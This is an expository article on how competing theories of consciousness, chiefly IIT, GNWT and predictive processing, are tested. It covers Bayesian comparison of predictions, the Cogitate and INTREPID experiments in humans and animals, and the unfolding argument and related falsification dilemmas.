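| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly shorter | High |
| Active inference | Unchanged | Medium |

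The analysts will build a statistical model for each theory, in which the results its proponents expect are more probable from the start. They will fit every model to the same data and calculate each model's evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. Dividing one model's evidence by another's gives the Bayes factor for the two theories.

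The consortium will also combine the results of its different experiments. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues advise against judging the outcome before then, because each experiment tests one theory more directly than the others (*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, 2025). Proponents of the other theories need extra assumptions to make a prediction, so they are less confident in it.

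Karl Friston, one of the three scientists who proposed the method, is also the lead theorist for active inference, so one of the adversaries helped design the scoring. However, the predictions are public and the consortium plans to release the data, so other researchers could redo the comparison with different numbers.

### Where the probabilities come from

Some theories supply their own probabilities. Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, describes the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory implied 1.75 arc seconds and Newton's 0.87. The two expeditions measured about 1.98 and 1.61. The probability of these results under Einstein's theory didn't depend on how confident he was, because the theory gave a number and the astronomers could estimate their measurement error.

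Theories of consciousness rarely make numerical predictions. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theorists predicted the direction of the effect at the blind spot but not its size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that IIT allows any contraction of up to 20 percent and neurorepresentationalism any contraction of up to 4 percent, with every value in each range equally probable. A measured contraction of 2 percent would then be five times as probable under neurorepresentationalism, even though IIT predicted the correct direction. If IIT's range stopped at 5 percent instead, the factor would be only 1.25. The analysts' choice of range could therefore decide the result.

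Penalizing a wide range is reasonable. Chis-Ciure reports that Corcoran and colleagues call precise predictions "riskier bets", which gain more support when they succeed. But the penalty is fair only if the range comes from the theory. Someone also has to turn a theorist's "medium" confidence into a number, and two theorists may mean different things by it.

The probability of missing a real signal is just as important. In the invented example it was 0.2. When IIT's proponents blame the missing synchrony on sparse electrodes, they in effect claim that this probability was much higher. If it had been 0.7, Anna's credence in the core and implementation would have fallen only from 0.30 to 0.25, and her credence in the core from 0.50 to 0.46. Chis-Ciure observes that IIT's proponents and the consortium agree about which claim the synchrony test targeted, and disagree only about whether the data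 were good enough to test it. In a Bayesian analysis, most of their dispute would concern this number. Researchers could estimate it by adding artificial synchrony to real recordings and counting how often their analysis misses it.

Finally, Anna needs to know how probable the outcome is if the theory is false, which depends on what its rivals predict. Because other theories make the same decoding predictions, those results would have been fairly probable even if IIT or GNWT were false, so they should raise anyone's credence in either theory only slightly.

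### Three methods, one experiment

If the consortium's three recording methods were independent, their combined results would be strong evidence. Suppose each method has a 0.2 probability of missing a real signal, and all three find nothing. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if the core and implementation are both true, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 otherwise. Anna's credence that both are true would fall from 0.30 to 0.005, compared with 0.09 after a single failure.

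But the methods were not fully independent. The participants and equipment differed, which helps, but everyone did essentially the same task with the same pictures. The analyses also shared assumptions. For example, if the synchrony that IIT requires occurs at lower frequencies, a search for lasting gamma synchrony would miss it with both electrodes and MEG.

Even a small chance of a shared fault can greatly weaken the combined evidence. If half of each method's 0.2 probability of missing the signal comes from a fault that would affect all three, the probability that all three miss a real signal is about 0.1 instead of 0.008, and Anna's credence falls only to about 0.06. The two extra methods then add little to the first. To combine the methods properly, analysts would have to list the assumptions the methods share and estimate how likely each is to be wrong.

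The tests of lasting posterior activity and lasting posterior information used many of the same electrodes, in the same patients, on the same trials, so counting them as two independent successes for IIT would also exaggerate the evidence.

### Central and peripheral predictions

In a Bayesian analysis, nobody needs to label predictions critical or non-critical if the theorists say how probable the implementation is, given the core. The table shows how this probability affects Anna's credence in the core, which starts at 0.5 as before.

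| Probability of the implementation, given the core | Core after a failure | Core after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

If theorists commit only weakly to an implementation, their theory loses less support when the implementation fails, but also gains less when it succeeds. If they state the probability in advance, they cannot call a prediction peripheral after it fails or central after it succeeds.

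It may be hard to agree on that probability. Chis-Ciure notes that Negro judged all three predictions of the joint experiment to be quite peripheral, because they depend on many assumptions about the brain. But when Negro and others later mapped how IIT's claims depend on one another, the synchrony prediction was the most important of the theory's neural predictions. Chis-Ciure argues that both judgements can be correct, because a prediction can have an important place in a theory's structure without following reliably from its core.

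Sometimes it is unclear what a theory predicted. According to Chis-Ciure, the final preregistration did not make the gamma band part of IIT's pass or fail criteria for synchrony, although the published paper and IIT's proponents describe the prediction as being about gamma. Nobody can say whether lasting synchrony at lower frequencies would have counted as a success, so it would be pointless to assign the prediction a probability.

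Chis-Ciure suggests a simpler rule for when researchers cannot agree on the probabilities. Before the experiment, the theorists write down which part of the theory each outcome would count against. They may claim support for a part of the theory only if a matching failure would have counted against that part or a deeper one. If the Cogitate theorists had agreed that a failure would count only against the implementation, they could have claimed support only for the implementation. The rule does not measure how strong the support is, and Chis-Ciure accepts that a complete probability model would make it unnecessary. But Chis-Ciure writes that consciousness researchers have no agreed model connecting a theory's core to the data.

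### When all the theories may be false

Anna's calculation included the possibility that the core was false. A comparison that assumes one of two theories is true leaves out the possibility that both are false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the results had a probability of 0.02 under theory A and 0.004 under theory B. If Anna starts with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, she ends up 83 percent confident in A.

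Now suppose that she starts with a credence of 0.3 in each theory and 0.4 in both being false, and that the results had a probability of 0.2 if both are false. Her credence in A then falls to 7 percent, and her credence that both are false rises to 92 percent. The results still favour A over B by five to one.

The 0.2 is hard to justify, because "some other theory is true" is not itself a theory and so does not imply how probable any result is. One remedy is to include a neutral model, in which no theory determines which results are more probable. Ferrante and colleagues did something similar when they examined how long brain activity lasted. In the gamma activity they recorded with MEG, none of the models based on IIT or GNWT fitted the data adequately in any of the 26 areas tested. If they had compared only those models with one another, one would still have fitted best.

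Abbatecola and colleagues expect that they might get a result no theory implies, such as space near the blind spot looking larger. They would then use the result to revise the theories. A neutral model would help here too, by showing that the best-scoring theory had done worse than no theory at all. But a theory can beat a neutral model and still be false, since a true rival outside the comparison might imply the same results.

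According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025), it is unclear how to weigh the results of several adversarial collaborations against each other. The Bayesian method solves this only in part because, as Robinson and colleagues point out, every theory in the comparison needs a prediction about every experiment. IIT is in both the Cogitate and the INTREPID collaborations, but that is not enough to rank GNWT against active inference. GNWT's proponents would first have to say what they expect at the blind spot, and active inference's proponents would have to say what they expect in the prefrontal cortex when a face disappears from the screen. The Cogitate results are already public, so it is too late to make the second prediction in advance.

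## The tests that followed

The 2025 experiment by Ferrante and colleagues left gaps in the data that better statistics cannot fill. Every participant saw every picture, so the researchers could not compare seeing a face with missing it. Each electrode averaged over many neurons, and the researchers observed brains without intervening in them. Several newer projects address these gaps, but by 2026 they had produced mostly published plans and conference presentations.

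### Faces behind a video game

To compare seeing a picture with missing it, researchers need one that people sometimes see and sometimes miss even though it stays the same. They usually make the picture very faint or mask it, which degrades it even when people do see it. In its second experiment, the COGITATE Consortium kept the pictures clear and drew attention away from them. Participants played an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background, sometimes unnoticed. The consortium again used several kinds of brain recording, including fMRI, MEG and EEG.

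This design can show whether the lasting posterior activity in the first experiment depended on the experience or only on the image. If the activity lasts just as long when a player misses the face, IIT's proponents can no longer count it as evidence. If it fades early or never starts, their evidence becomes stronger, but recurrent processing theory gains as much. Researchers can also measure brain activity just before each picture appears, to test the rival accounts that IIT and global neuronal workspace theory give of why people miss things.

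The difficulty is to find out what a player saw without turning every picture into a question. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, describe the solution:

1. On a third of the trials, the game pauses half a second after the picture appeared, just as it disappears, and the player says whether there was a picture.
2. The researchers sort these trials into seen and unseen, and train a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) to tell them apart from the brain recordings.
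3. The classifier labels the other two thirds of the EEG trials, on which nobody asked anything, as seen or unseen.
4. The researchers compare brain activity between the two groups of labelled trials.

The table shows which signals distinguished seen from unseen pictures.

| Signal | Time after the picture appeared | Trials with a question | Trials without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual awareness negativity, over the back of the head | About 220–270 milliseconds | Present | Present |
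| A negative wave over the front and middle of the head (the N2), with a positive wave over both sides of the back | About 320–550 milliseconds | Present | Present |
| P3b | About 800–1,000 milliseconds | Present | Absent |

The P3b came 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question, which suggests that it reflects answering the question rather than the experience itself. This agrees with earlier experiments in which the wave disappeared when people did not have to report. Pitts and colleagues suggest that awareness may require a second stage of processing after the visual awareness negativity, and that the middle pair of waves marks this stage.

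The results from the labelled trials should be treated with caution because the classifier learned from the same kind of recording in which the researchers then looked for differences. If it relied on the two earlier signals to label trials as "seen", those signals were bound to appear in the "seen" group. The absence of the P3b is not guaranteed in this way, but the classifier's mistakes could have hidden a small P3b, since every unseen trial in the "seen" group dilutes the difference between the groups. The players also knew that a question might follow any picture, so the background pictures were never completely irrelevant to them.

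Supporters of both theories, and of others, can find some support in these results. The visual awareness negativity appears at about the time that recurrent processing theory implies. A defender of GNWT could interpret the later signal as ignition, since it occurs in roughly the right period and is present even when participants make no report. However, part of that signal comes from the back of the head, and scalp voltages are a poor guide to which brain areas produced them. Locating the source would require the MEG and fMRI data.

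IIT's proponents also make a more specific prediction. If two people see the same face while doing different tasks, their experience of it should be much the same, so the accompanying posterior pattern should be stable across the tasks. A decoder trained on activity from one task should then recognise faces in the other. GNWT's supporters can accept this too, so a failed prediction would be more informative than a successful one. The results on the poster concern the timing of signals and do not settle this prediction.

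Pitts and colleagues presented their findings as a poster in May 2026. The consortium has shared its results from the game through posters and talks, and its website lists the release of the second experiment as still in preparation. The poster's abstract gives no effect sizes, so nobody outside the project can yet judge how strong the effects are.

### Two rivals from predictive processing

The INTREPID collaboration, led from the University of Amsterdam, tests a claim of IIT that the Cogitate experiments do not test. It also tests two predictive processing theories, which differ on what turns the brain's guess about the world into an experience.

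Active inference, whose lead theorist is Friston, gives action the central role. The brain chooses its next action, such as moving the eyes or shifting attention, by estimating which choice will leave it least uncertain about the world. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page, people can consciously see something only when they look at it or notice it. Cyriel Pennartz, who directs the project, gives the example of reaching for an object and learning by touch that it feels like an apple (Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025)).

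According to Pennartz's own theory, neurorepresentationalism, consciousness doesn't require action. Single neurons and small groups represent details, such as a colour or an edge. Larger networks combine these details across several senses into a representation of the person's whole surroundings. Experience arises at this highest level, while the lower levels continue to supply the details. Movement and attention can help, but a person who lay still and attended to nothing in particular would still be conscious.

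Both theories count only active neurons as contributing to experience, whereas IIT counts some silent ones. Suppose a neuron in Anna's visual cortex would fire if a light appeared at the upper right of her view. No light appears, so it stays silent. In IIT, silence is one of the neuron's possible states, and it constrains what the neighbouring neurons can have done just before and will do next. If an experimenter now makes the neuron unable to fire, it stays silent but no longer has causes and effects within the main complex. Anna's cause-effect structure changes, so her experience should change too, although no neuron has altered its activity.

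In *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues (2025) explain that, if IIT is right, disabling all the silent neurons in the visual areas of one hemisphere should collapse the subject's experience of half of space, though disabling just one would make little difference. The result would resemble hemineglect, a condition in which stroke patients lose awareness of one side of their surroundings.

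Friston and Pennartz think it makes no sense that silent neurons could contribute to experience. A silent neuron sends no signals, so whether it could have sent one can't affect the rest of the brain. This prediction is also much closer to IIT's core than any tested in the 2025 experiment. A defender of IIT can drop the gamma-band prediction or redraw the main complex, but the claim that silent units contribute follows almost directly from identifying experience with a structure of causes and effects. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), the theorists' own joint review, also considers which predictions belong to each theory's core and which to its auxiliary claims.

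### Switching off neurons that are already silent

Nobody can disable chosen neurons in a healthy volunteer, so Takahashi and colleagues planned the experiment for mice. They use optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein and then control them with light. Here, red light stops the neurons from firing.

A mouse faces a screen on which two striped patches appear for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. It gets a drop of milk if it licks a spout on the side where the midpoint between the patches lies. The patches are either 106 degrees to the left and 34 degrees to the right, which puts the midpoint on the left, or the mirror image. Mice also practise with single patches, for which they have to lick on the patch's side. A mouse that had lost the right half of space would see only the left patch, and would probably lick left in both arrangements.

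While the patches are on the screen, a projector shines red light onto V1 in the left hemisphere, which handles the right side of the view. The light avoids the places in V1 that respond to the patches, and a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around them, so the neurons that process the patches keep working. It turns off before activity related to licking spreads to the rest of V1.

V1 is never completely quiet, so the researchers vary how active the unresponsive neurons are by changing the background on the screen. In pilot recordings from two mice, they also switched V1 off and checked whether activity fell in the anterior cingulate cortex, which receives signals from V1. The neurorepresentationalists need this check because they hold that weak background activity matters for experience only if it is strong enough to influence other areas.

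| Background | Activity in the unresponsive part of V1 | After the light: IIT | After the light: neurorepresentationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Indistinguishable from zero | Mouse loses the right half of space | No change |
| Black | Some, but without a measurable effect elsewhere | Mouse loses the right half of space | No change |
| Fixed random pattern | Enough to affect other areas | Mouse loses the right half of space | Mouse loses the right half of space |

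The grey and black backgrounds therefore distinguish these two theories, but the random pattern does not. Active inference's proponents expect no loss of space with any background. They expect the mice's speed or accuracy to change when the light removes background activity, but don't say whether the mice will do better or worse. A prediction this vague is hard to refute, and in a Bayesian comparison it would add little support for the theory if it came true.

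The team plans to record sessions for each background until the Bayes factor passes 3 in favour of an effect or of no effect, or until it has 21 sessions. It estimates that 11 or 12 sessions will usually be enough, and they must come from at least four mice. A second laboratory, at Columbia University, will repeat the experiment.

If the mice do lose half of space with a grey background, the result would be strong evidence against the two rival theories, but their supporters could argue that the light had changed the brain's activity. Activity that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may not be zero, especially when estimated from a small sample. The neurons might also have been about to fire in response to signals from elsewhere in the cortex, and the light would then have stopped them. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the other areas received the same signals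 with and without the light.

Yet if the signals were the same, it is hard to see how the mouse could lick differently, because its tongue muscles respond only to neurons that fire. The more thoroughly the experimenters ensure that they have disabled only silent neurons, the less reason they have to expect the mouse's behaviour to change, whatever happens to its experience. Tononi co-wrote the protocol, so IIT's side has accepted that the collapse should show in behaviour. If nothing changes, it would be awkward for a defender of IIT to say afterwards that the mouse's experience of space had vanished without affecting what it did.

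The choice of area would give a defender of IIT a better excuse. The prediction ideally concerns silent neurons in both V1 and the higher visual areas, which also have grid-like maps of space. Takahashi and colleagues disable them only in V1, because the higher areas are too small to do this without affecting the responsive parts. If the mice perform as usual, IIT's proponents could say that the remaining grids had preserved the experience of space. The theorists could prevent this by agreeing beforehand how much of the effect should come from V1 alone.

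### Blind spots, brain damage and looking

Unlike mice, people can describe what they see, so INTREPID's second line of work looks for cases in people where part of the visual cortex is naturally disabled. Abbatecola and colleagues study the blind spot. Less visual cortex is devoted to it than to other parts of the visual field, so IIT's proponents expect less space in experience there too.

Participants wear red and green glasses so that the researchers can show a pair of dots to one eye at a time. Two pairs appear one after the other, overlapping briefly, and the participant says which pair is closer together. A pair may straddle the blind spot or lie above or below it. The researchers vary one pair's spacing until the two spacings look equal, as Song and colleagues did in their training experiment.

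If dots on either side of the blind spot looked closer together than the same dots elsewhere, this would be good evidence for IIT, because the difference in wiring exists in nearly everybody and requires no training or damage. The researchers expect any effect to be small, so they plan to test 32 people in each of three tasks, at laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto. A natural control is to show the dots to the other eye, which can see that part of the view. But IIT's proponents expect, with low confidence, some contraction there as well, so comparing eyes may not separate the theories as clearly as comparing locations.

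The University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the parallel study of patients with damage to the early visual cortex, where neurons are gone rather than deprived of input. But a distortion in these patients would be harder to interpret than one at the blind spot, because the brain may reorganise itself after a stroke and patients learn to compensate for what they can't see.

The project's third experiment tests active inference. It uses motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a steady target disappears from awareness while a pattern moves around it, though the target stays on the screen. Robinson and colleagues compare two ways the target can reappear. In the active condition, participants move their eyes towards the target after it vanishes and report when they see it again. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, replaying the shifts that earlier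 eye movements produced. The eyes therefore receive much the same images in both conditions, but participants cause the change only in the active one.

If the target returned sooner in the active condition, the result would support active inference, since neither rival theory requires action. But it would show only that action helps the target return, whereas Friston's theory claims that experience cannot change without active inference. The theory also counts a shift of attention as an action, and participants who keep their eyes still can shift their attention. The passive condition therefore reduces active inference but does not remove it, so a target that returned in that condition would not refute the theory.

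### Who runs the project, and how far it has got

INTREPID separates theorists from experimenters less strictly than Cogitate did. Umberto Olcese, who leads the mouse experiment, works in the same group as Pennartz. Melanie Boly, who defended IIT after the 2025 results, leads the patient study. Jakob Hohwy, who leads the test of active inference, co-authored the Bayesian method the project will use to score the theories. The project compensates by having a second laboratory repeat each experiment. A committee also checks the replications and analyses, although two of its three members work at the University of Amsterdam. The theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started.

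The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the work with 3.85 million dollars from March 2022 to February 2025, according to its page *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory*. In June 2026 the page listed a protocol and several side studies, but no results from the main experiments. In one side study, researchers found that frontal areas start the activity that accompanies a report, while the parietal cortex determines whether that activity travels back to the visual cortex. The mouse experiment was in the early stages of data collection when Takahashi and colleagues published their plan in February 2025. The blind-spot team had expected its results by the end of that year.

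### Single neurons in monkeys and mice

Another collaboration tests IIT against GNWT again, this time in animals. Gibbons and colleagues published the protocol in February 2026. They use Neuropixels probes, which are thin needles with many recording sites. Each probe can pick up 50 to 200 separate neurons in a session. They plan to record from five brain areas at once in two macaque monkeys and up to 20 mice.

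Recording from separate neurons addresses GNWT's best defence after the 2025 experiment, that the electrodes averaged over too many neurons. If the prefrontal cortex contains information about which way a face is turned, these recordings are much more likely to reveal it. In monkeys, both theories can pass a decoding test only if a decoder identifies a picture's orientation as well as its category.

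Animals can't use buttons labelled "face", so the researchers train them to respond to targets. A monkey first sees the face or object it has to look for. Two pictures then appear one at a time, each followed by a green and a red circle. If a picture was the target, the monkey moves its eyes to the green circle. Otherwise it keeps looking at the centre. Half the mice learn to lick a spout when they see a particular pattern of stripes and to ignore sounds. The other half learn to lick when they hear a particular tone and to ignore images.

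These responses show that an animal has recognised its target. But the main analyses use stimuli irrelevant to the task, because activity in response to them is least likely to reflect the task, and the animal does nothing when they appear. Gibbons and colleagues assume that it experiences them because they are strong, last up to a second and a half and have nothing to compete with. In the human experiment, the researchers could at least check this by giving other volunteers a surprise memory test. With the monkeys, they can compare a visible stimulus with one that is probably invisible, because on some trials a face appears for only 20 milliseconds, sometimes followed by a mask that should hide it.

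#### Interfering with the prefrontal cortex

Most importantly, the researchers will also disturb the prefrontal cortex during some trials. For the half second after the stimulus appears, they will stimulate the region electrically in monkeys and silence it with light in mice, then see how well a decoder can identify the stimulus from activity further back in the brain.

For GNWT to pass, the manipulation has to make decoding from the parietal cortex worse in mice, and either better or worse in monkeys, where the effect of the stimulation is harder to predict. IIT passes if decoding from the parietal cortex or the sensory areas remains better than chance. Both theories would pass if, to use invented numbers, accuracy in the mouse's parietal cortex fell from 90 percent to 70 percent, with chance at 50. IIT's criterion is also easy to meet, because signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex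 without passing through the prefrontal cortex. GNWT's proponents also expect sensory areas to keep the information early on.

The experiment's most informative result would be for parietal decoding to stay the same with the prefrontal cortex silenced, in which case GNWT would fail. Even then, the researchers would not know whether the animal still saw the face, because they silence the prefrontal cortex during irrelevant stimuli, to which the animal does not respond. Boly, Koch and Tononi's prediction that people would see a face without a working prefrontal cortex would remain untested.

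#### Predictions that have changed since 2018

GNWT's proponents have adjusted their predictions for this collaboration. In the Cogitate protocol, they expected ignition when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared, with the content stored silently in between. For the animals, they expect ignition when the stimulus appears, then active maintenance for as long as the animal remains conscious of it. They are only weakly committed to a second ignition, since the animal may not notice the stimulus disappear.

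Stating this explanation before the recordings is better than adding it afterwards, but it still makes the theory harder to refute, because an animal can't report whether it noticed. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that one test is whether trials fall into two distinct groups, one with a clear response and one with none. A response that was weak on every trial, or absent on all of them, would make the explanation much less plausible.

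The protocol offers a better test of IIT's synchrony prediction than the 2025 experiment could, though not quite the one IIT's proponents asked for. The analysis will use neurons whose activity stays raised from shortly after the stimulus appears until it disappears, which addresses their complaint about brief responses. But in monkeys, the sensory probes go into face and object areas of the temporal cortex, not V1 or V2. In mice, the protocol includes V1, but the criterion concerns synchrony within a sensory area, not between face areas and V1. Lasting synchrony would support IIT but leave open whether there is a link between face areas and V1, which failed to appear in people.

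The researchers will collect data until the Bayes factor reaches 10, a stricter threshold than INTREPID's, or they reach their limits of 15 sessions per monkey and four recordings per area in each mouse. The protocol reports pilot recordings from seven mice, in which a decoder could identify an irrelevant stimulus from the sensory cortex. The monkey work takes place at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Tononi is based, so independent checks on the data will matter, as they did for Cogitate.

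### Consequences for higher-order and recurrent theories

Testing IIT and GNWT in animals also tests some related theories. Gibbons and colleagues point out that higher-order theories also give the prefrontal cortex an important role, and that re-entry theories, which include recurrent processing theory, emphasise parietal and sensory areas. They treat their results as evidence about the brain that may bear on many theories.

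Like GNWT, some higher-order theories hold that the prefrontal cortex represents the content of experience, and recordings from single prefrontal neurons are a good way to test them. Other higher-order theories hold that the visual areas represent this content. Silencing the prefrontal cortex is a better test of these theories, provided that researchers can tell whether the animal still sees.

The video game is a sharper test of recurrent processing theory. If experience arises from feedback among sensory areas at about 200 milliseconds, the later stage that Pitts and colleagues found should result from seeing rather than be necessary for it. To test this, an experimenter would have to find pictures that produce the earlier signal without the later one, and then ask the player whether there had been a face. If the player said no, a defender of the theory could still answer that the player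 saw the face but didn't notice having seen it.

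## Why tests that rely on reports may not be able to decide

Tests of IIT and GNWT all depend at some point on what subjects say or do. Even when researchers record the brain without asking for a report, they rely on other reports to establish that people can see the stimulus. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) contends that such evidence can never support a theory like IIT. Kleiner and Hoel later extended the problem to almost every theory of consciousness.

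### Removing the feedback from a network

IIT assigns a phi of zero to any network without feedback. Yet such a network can, in principle, produce the same outputs as one with feedback.

Suppose neurons A and B send signals to each other. What B does at step three depends on what A did at step two, which depends on what B did at step one. An engineer can unfold this loop by building a separate copy of the pair for each step and connecting each copy only to the next. Signals then travel in one direction, and the third copy does what the original pair would have done at step three.

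Unfolding takes a lot of hardware. Unfolding a network that updates a thousand times a second would take 1,000 copies of it to cover one second and 86.4 million to cover a day. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on feedback in vision, explains that any network running for a limited time has an unfolded equivalent, but some of these are unrealistic to build.

Doerig and colleagues treat an experiment as a process with inputs, such as a picture or direct brain stimulation, and outputs, such as a button press. A feedforward twin of Ben's brain, a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, would therefore respond like Ben in every such experiment. It would describe the face, fail to report it when a mask followed, and report the usual flips in binocular rivalry.

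They set out the argument in four premises:

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on subjects' reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a feedforward system with the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that a certain kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

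IIT's proponents must either accept that the twin is conscious, which makes their theory false, or deny it, which is a claim no experiment can check. Recurrent processing theory has the same problem because it also makes feedback essential to consciousness.

IIT's proponents had already chosen the second option. Tononi and Koch accepted that a feedforward system could match a person's behaviour over a limited time and still experience nothing, making it a "perfect" zombie.

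Doerig and colleagues also apply the argument to part of a brain. If surgeons replaced the areas that process sound with a feedforward implant that received and sent exactly the same signals, the rest of the brain would work as before, so the patient would still say that the rain sounds like music. But the implant would have a phi of zero, so IIT implies that the patient's experience of sound would have changed or disappeared.

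The mismatch can also go the other way. An engineer could insert a device with arbitrarily high phi into a feedforward network, followed by a second device that undoes its effect on the signals, so that the outputs stay the same. The same method could produce a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues argue that brains have so much feedback, even if it is dispensable, because it usually lets them do the same work with fewer neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. High phi may therefore accompany consciousness in people only because efficient brains tend to have it. This would explain why the perturbational complexity index distinguishes waking from dreamless sleep, even if IIT is false.

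### A tollbooth that counts to eight

The feedforward twin is usually much larger, so a defender of IIT could say that the two networks differ in more than feedback. Hanson and Walker avoid this problem in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) by using two circuits of equal size. As they had explained in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), neither system has an advantage in memory when both have the same number of states.

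Each circuit controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. A circuit needs eight internal states to keep count, and three on-off bits have exactly eight combinations. The circuits differ in which combination they use for each state.

| Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
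| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth quarter returns either circuit to 000, and the barrier lifts.

The right-hand column is ordinary binary counting with the smallest digit first. The first bit flips with every coin, the second flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1. Each bit depends only on itself and on the bits to its left, so phi is zero in every state.

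In the other circuit, influence runs both ways. The first bit flips when the third is 0 and becomes the opposite of the second when the third is 1. The third bit in turn depends on the first two. Hanson and Walker calculated that phi is above zero in all eight of this circuit's states.

A driver could not tell the booths apart. If researchers judge by what a booth does, they have to judge both booths alike, and since the booths differ under IIT, IIT must be wrong about one of them. They could judge by the internal codes instead, but then they would need a reason to think that experience accompanies 110 rather than 100 after the first coin, and the only available reason is IIT itself. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already false by the first standard and impossible to test by the second.

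The example has limits. It works because the eight states divide into halves, such as odd and even numbers of coins, that always follow each other in the same way. Most systems lack this regularity, and their feedforward versions have to be larger. The booth also produces no reports of seeing or feeling anything, so a person who accepts IIT's conclusion about it has no report to explain away.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks whose units behave partly at random, as neurons do. One has four units and a phi of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feedforward chain with a phi of zero. The paper proves that an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay gets no evidence about which network it is, however many trials they run. By recording one internal unit, the experimenter could reach odds of 20 to 1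 in about 17 trials. They would then know the wiring, but would still need some way to find out whether it matters to experience.

### When the report leaves the prediction open

Kleiner and Hoel think the unfolding argument wrongly blames particular theories for a problem with how researchers test all of them. In formal terms, the comparison between predicted and inferred experience works as follows:

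- **Observations**, written *o*, are everything the researchers record in a trial. One part is internal data, such as a brain scan. Another part is report data, such as a button press.
- **The predicted experience**, pred(*o*), is what the theory implies about the subject's experience, given the internal data. It may be a set of possible experiences if the theory cannot narrow it down to one.
- **The inferred experience**, inf(*o*), is what the experimenter concludes from the report data.

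An observation falsifies the theory if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, that is, if

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*).

Their first result requires two assumptions. One is that the theory is minimally informative: whatever the internal data, some other internal data would imply an incompatible experience. This excludes only theories that give every system the same verdict. The other is that prediction and inference are independent, so that the internal data can change while the report stays the same. The proof can be followed with Ben in the scanner:

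1. Ben presses the button for "face". The theory, applied to his brain data, also implies that he sees a face, so there is no mismatch.
2. Because the theory is minimally informative, some other internal data would imply something incompatible, such as no experience at all.
3. Because prediction and inference are independent, there is a possible system that has those other internal data and also presses "face". Kleiner and Hoel call replacing Ben with this system a substitution.
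4. The experimenter relies only on the button press, so the inference is again that the subject sees a face.
5. The theory implies that this subject does not see a face, so the observation falsifies it.

The same argument applies to any report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. Possible substitutes for Ben include an unfolded network and a computer that reproduces his responses.

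This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that the inference from report to experience follows a single rule for all systems. A report of a face could be good evidence about Ben and poor evidence about his substitute. The proof shows that a theory and the rule that whatever reports a face experiences one cannot both be true, but it doesn't show which to give up.

### When the report fixes the prediction

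A theorist could rule out substitutions by making the prediction depend entirely on the report. A behaviourist, for example, might hold that being conscious of a face is nothing more than behaving as if one sees it. Kleiner and Hoel's second result is that no experiment can then contradict the theory:

1. Suppose the report data always fix the internal data that the theory uses.
2. A mismatch would require a report of "face" together with internal data that imply something else.
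3. But the report "face" can go with only one set of internal data, so each report has only one possible prediction.
4. Researchers can therefore check every possible pair of report and prediction before they test anyone. If all the pairs match, no observation can falsify the theory. If one does not, the theory is false without an experiment.

Together, these two results create a dilemma for theories of consciousness. If reports do not determine a theory's predictions, some possible system contradicts the theory, and if they do, experiments cannot test it.

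### IIT and GNWT in the dilemma

The first result applies to IIT because phi depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and many arrangements of parts can produce the same report.

Whether GNWT has the same problem as IIT depends on the version of the theory. The 2025 experiment tested a version in which consciousness requires ignition in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. A computer could report a face without any ignition, so this version has the problem.

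Doerig and colleagues consider GNWT exempt from their argument because they define the theory by a function, broadcasting, that does not depend on the wiring. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies its content to the next, so that other processes can read it at any point. They concede that the argument would apply to GNWT if its supporters considered feedback itself essential.

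The exemption does not hold up well, because a system can give the same answers without broadcasting. An extreme case is a lookup table that lists a response to every possible input. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, gives the example of two programs that sort a list by different steps and produce the same result. If a theory assigns experience to one program and not to another with identical outputs, substituting one for the other contradicts the theory. If it assigns the same experience to every program with those outputs, only the outputs matter, and the second problem arises.

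Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, agree that the unfolding argument would also rule out theories based on function, but they think that an argument that would make so much of cognitive neuroscience unscientific must have a faulty premise. Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, also replied to Kleiner and Hoel. According to Hoel, Ganesh objected that after a substitution, a functionalist theory's predictions should change along with the experimenter's inferences. Hoel answers that a theory whose predictions always follow the inferences can never fail a test.

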